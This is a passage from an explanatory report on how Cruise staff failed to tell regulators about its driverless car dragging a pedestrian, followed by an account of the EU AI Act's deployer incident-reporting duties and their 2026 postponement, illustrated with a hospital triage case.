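| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a written report with NHTSA that leaves it out |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials watch the full video and ask about the dragging |

The news spread quickly inside the company. During the 6:00 meeting, one engineer asked the person who had written the chat message whether anyone had mentioned the car's second movement. He replied that he would raise it, and within minutes the chief operating officer had told six other senior leaders.

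The information did not get through when Cruise staff met the regulators. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a senior company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. But the internet connection kept failing, and none of the six employees at the NHTSA meeting described what the regulators had missed. What the DMV saw remains in dispute. Most of the Cruise staff at that meeting said they showed the full video, but the DMV and one Cruise employee said the footage ended when the car first stopped.

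The first two written reports omitted the dragging for more ordinary reasons. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it for approval to several people, including the lawyer who had called the dragging the biggest issue. Nobody added it. A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, particularly the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning her condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, in November, after General Motors pressed for it.

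Senior leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. Some staff may also have assumed that the regulators had learned enough from the video, or that someone else would tell them the rest. Others noticed the gap and welcomed it. One employee told the investigators that a colleague who had attended the DMV meeting said they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask", a remark that made the employee uncomfortable. Anyone who heard the remark had good reason to check with the DMV, but doing so would have exposed the colleagues who had just briefed the agency.

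Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. However, the firm was working for the companies involved and had not interviewed the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission makes it hard to attribute the whole affair to a bad internet connection, although the charge concerned only the written report, not everything Cruise told every agency.

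The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. More than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the company first briefed a regulator. Quinn Emanuel found that no single person or team had taken responsibility for making sure the regulators knew. A deployer could give one person that job and have them send every regulator the same written list of known facts after each accident. Staff who spotted an omission would then know whom to tell.

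### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and to report problems with them in two situations. High-risk systems include those used in policing, hiring and emergency patient triage.

- If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it. It must also tell the provider (the company that put the system on the market) or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority, without undue delay.
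- If a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

A serious incident is a failure of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident to the authority once it finds a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

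These duties do not yet apply to deployers. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide. The new dates are December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists providers' own incident-reporting duties as applying from August 2, 2026, for AI in certain regulated products. Providers may therefore have to report incidents that the AI Act does not yet require deployers to disclose to them.

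#### How a nurse's observation would reach the authorities

Suppose the new rules apply, and the man near the bottom of the list dies. Article 26 gives the nurse no personal duty to report it. She fills in the hospital's form, and someone has to recognise that the ranking system may have contributed. If her manager records the death as a staffing problem, the process ends there. If not, the hospital decides whether the death is a serious incident and, if so, contacts the provider and the authority. If the system is also a medical device, most of the reporting follows medical-device law instead.

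The provider can compare the case with others from different hospitals, which the nurse can't do. But it has a reason to blame the hospital's staff, just as the hospital has a reason to blame the software. Telling the authority as well makes it harder for either of them to decide alone what went wrong. If the hospital does nothing, the nurse can go to the authority herself, with the whistleblower protection described earlier.

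This process suits police work less well. A deployer's duty to report does not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. And an officer who uses the system to look up his ex-wife's boyfriend may break the law without the system malfunctioning, so a fellow officer would normally report him through the force's misconduct channels.

The Act would also have done little about the three earlier cases, even if they had happened in Europe after 2027. It does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-safety law.

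The July 2026 amendment also weakened a rule that could have helped staff recognise AI problems. The original Act required deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support that understanding, partly because legislators considered the old duty too burdensome for small companies. A small clinic may well need less training than a large hospital, but a nurse who does not know that AI produced the patient list has no reason to mention AI when she reports the death.
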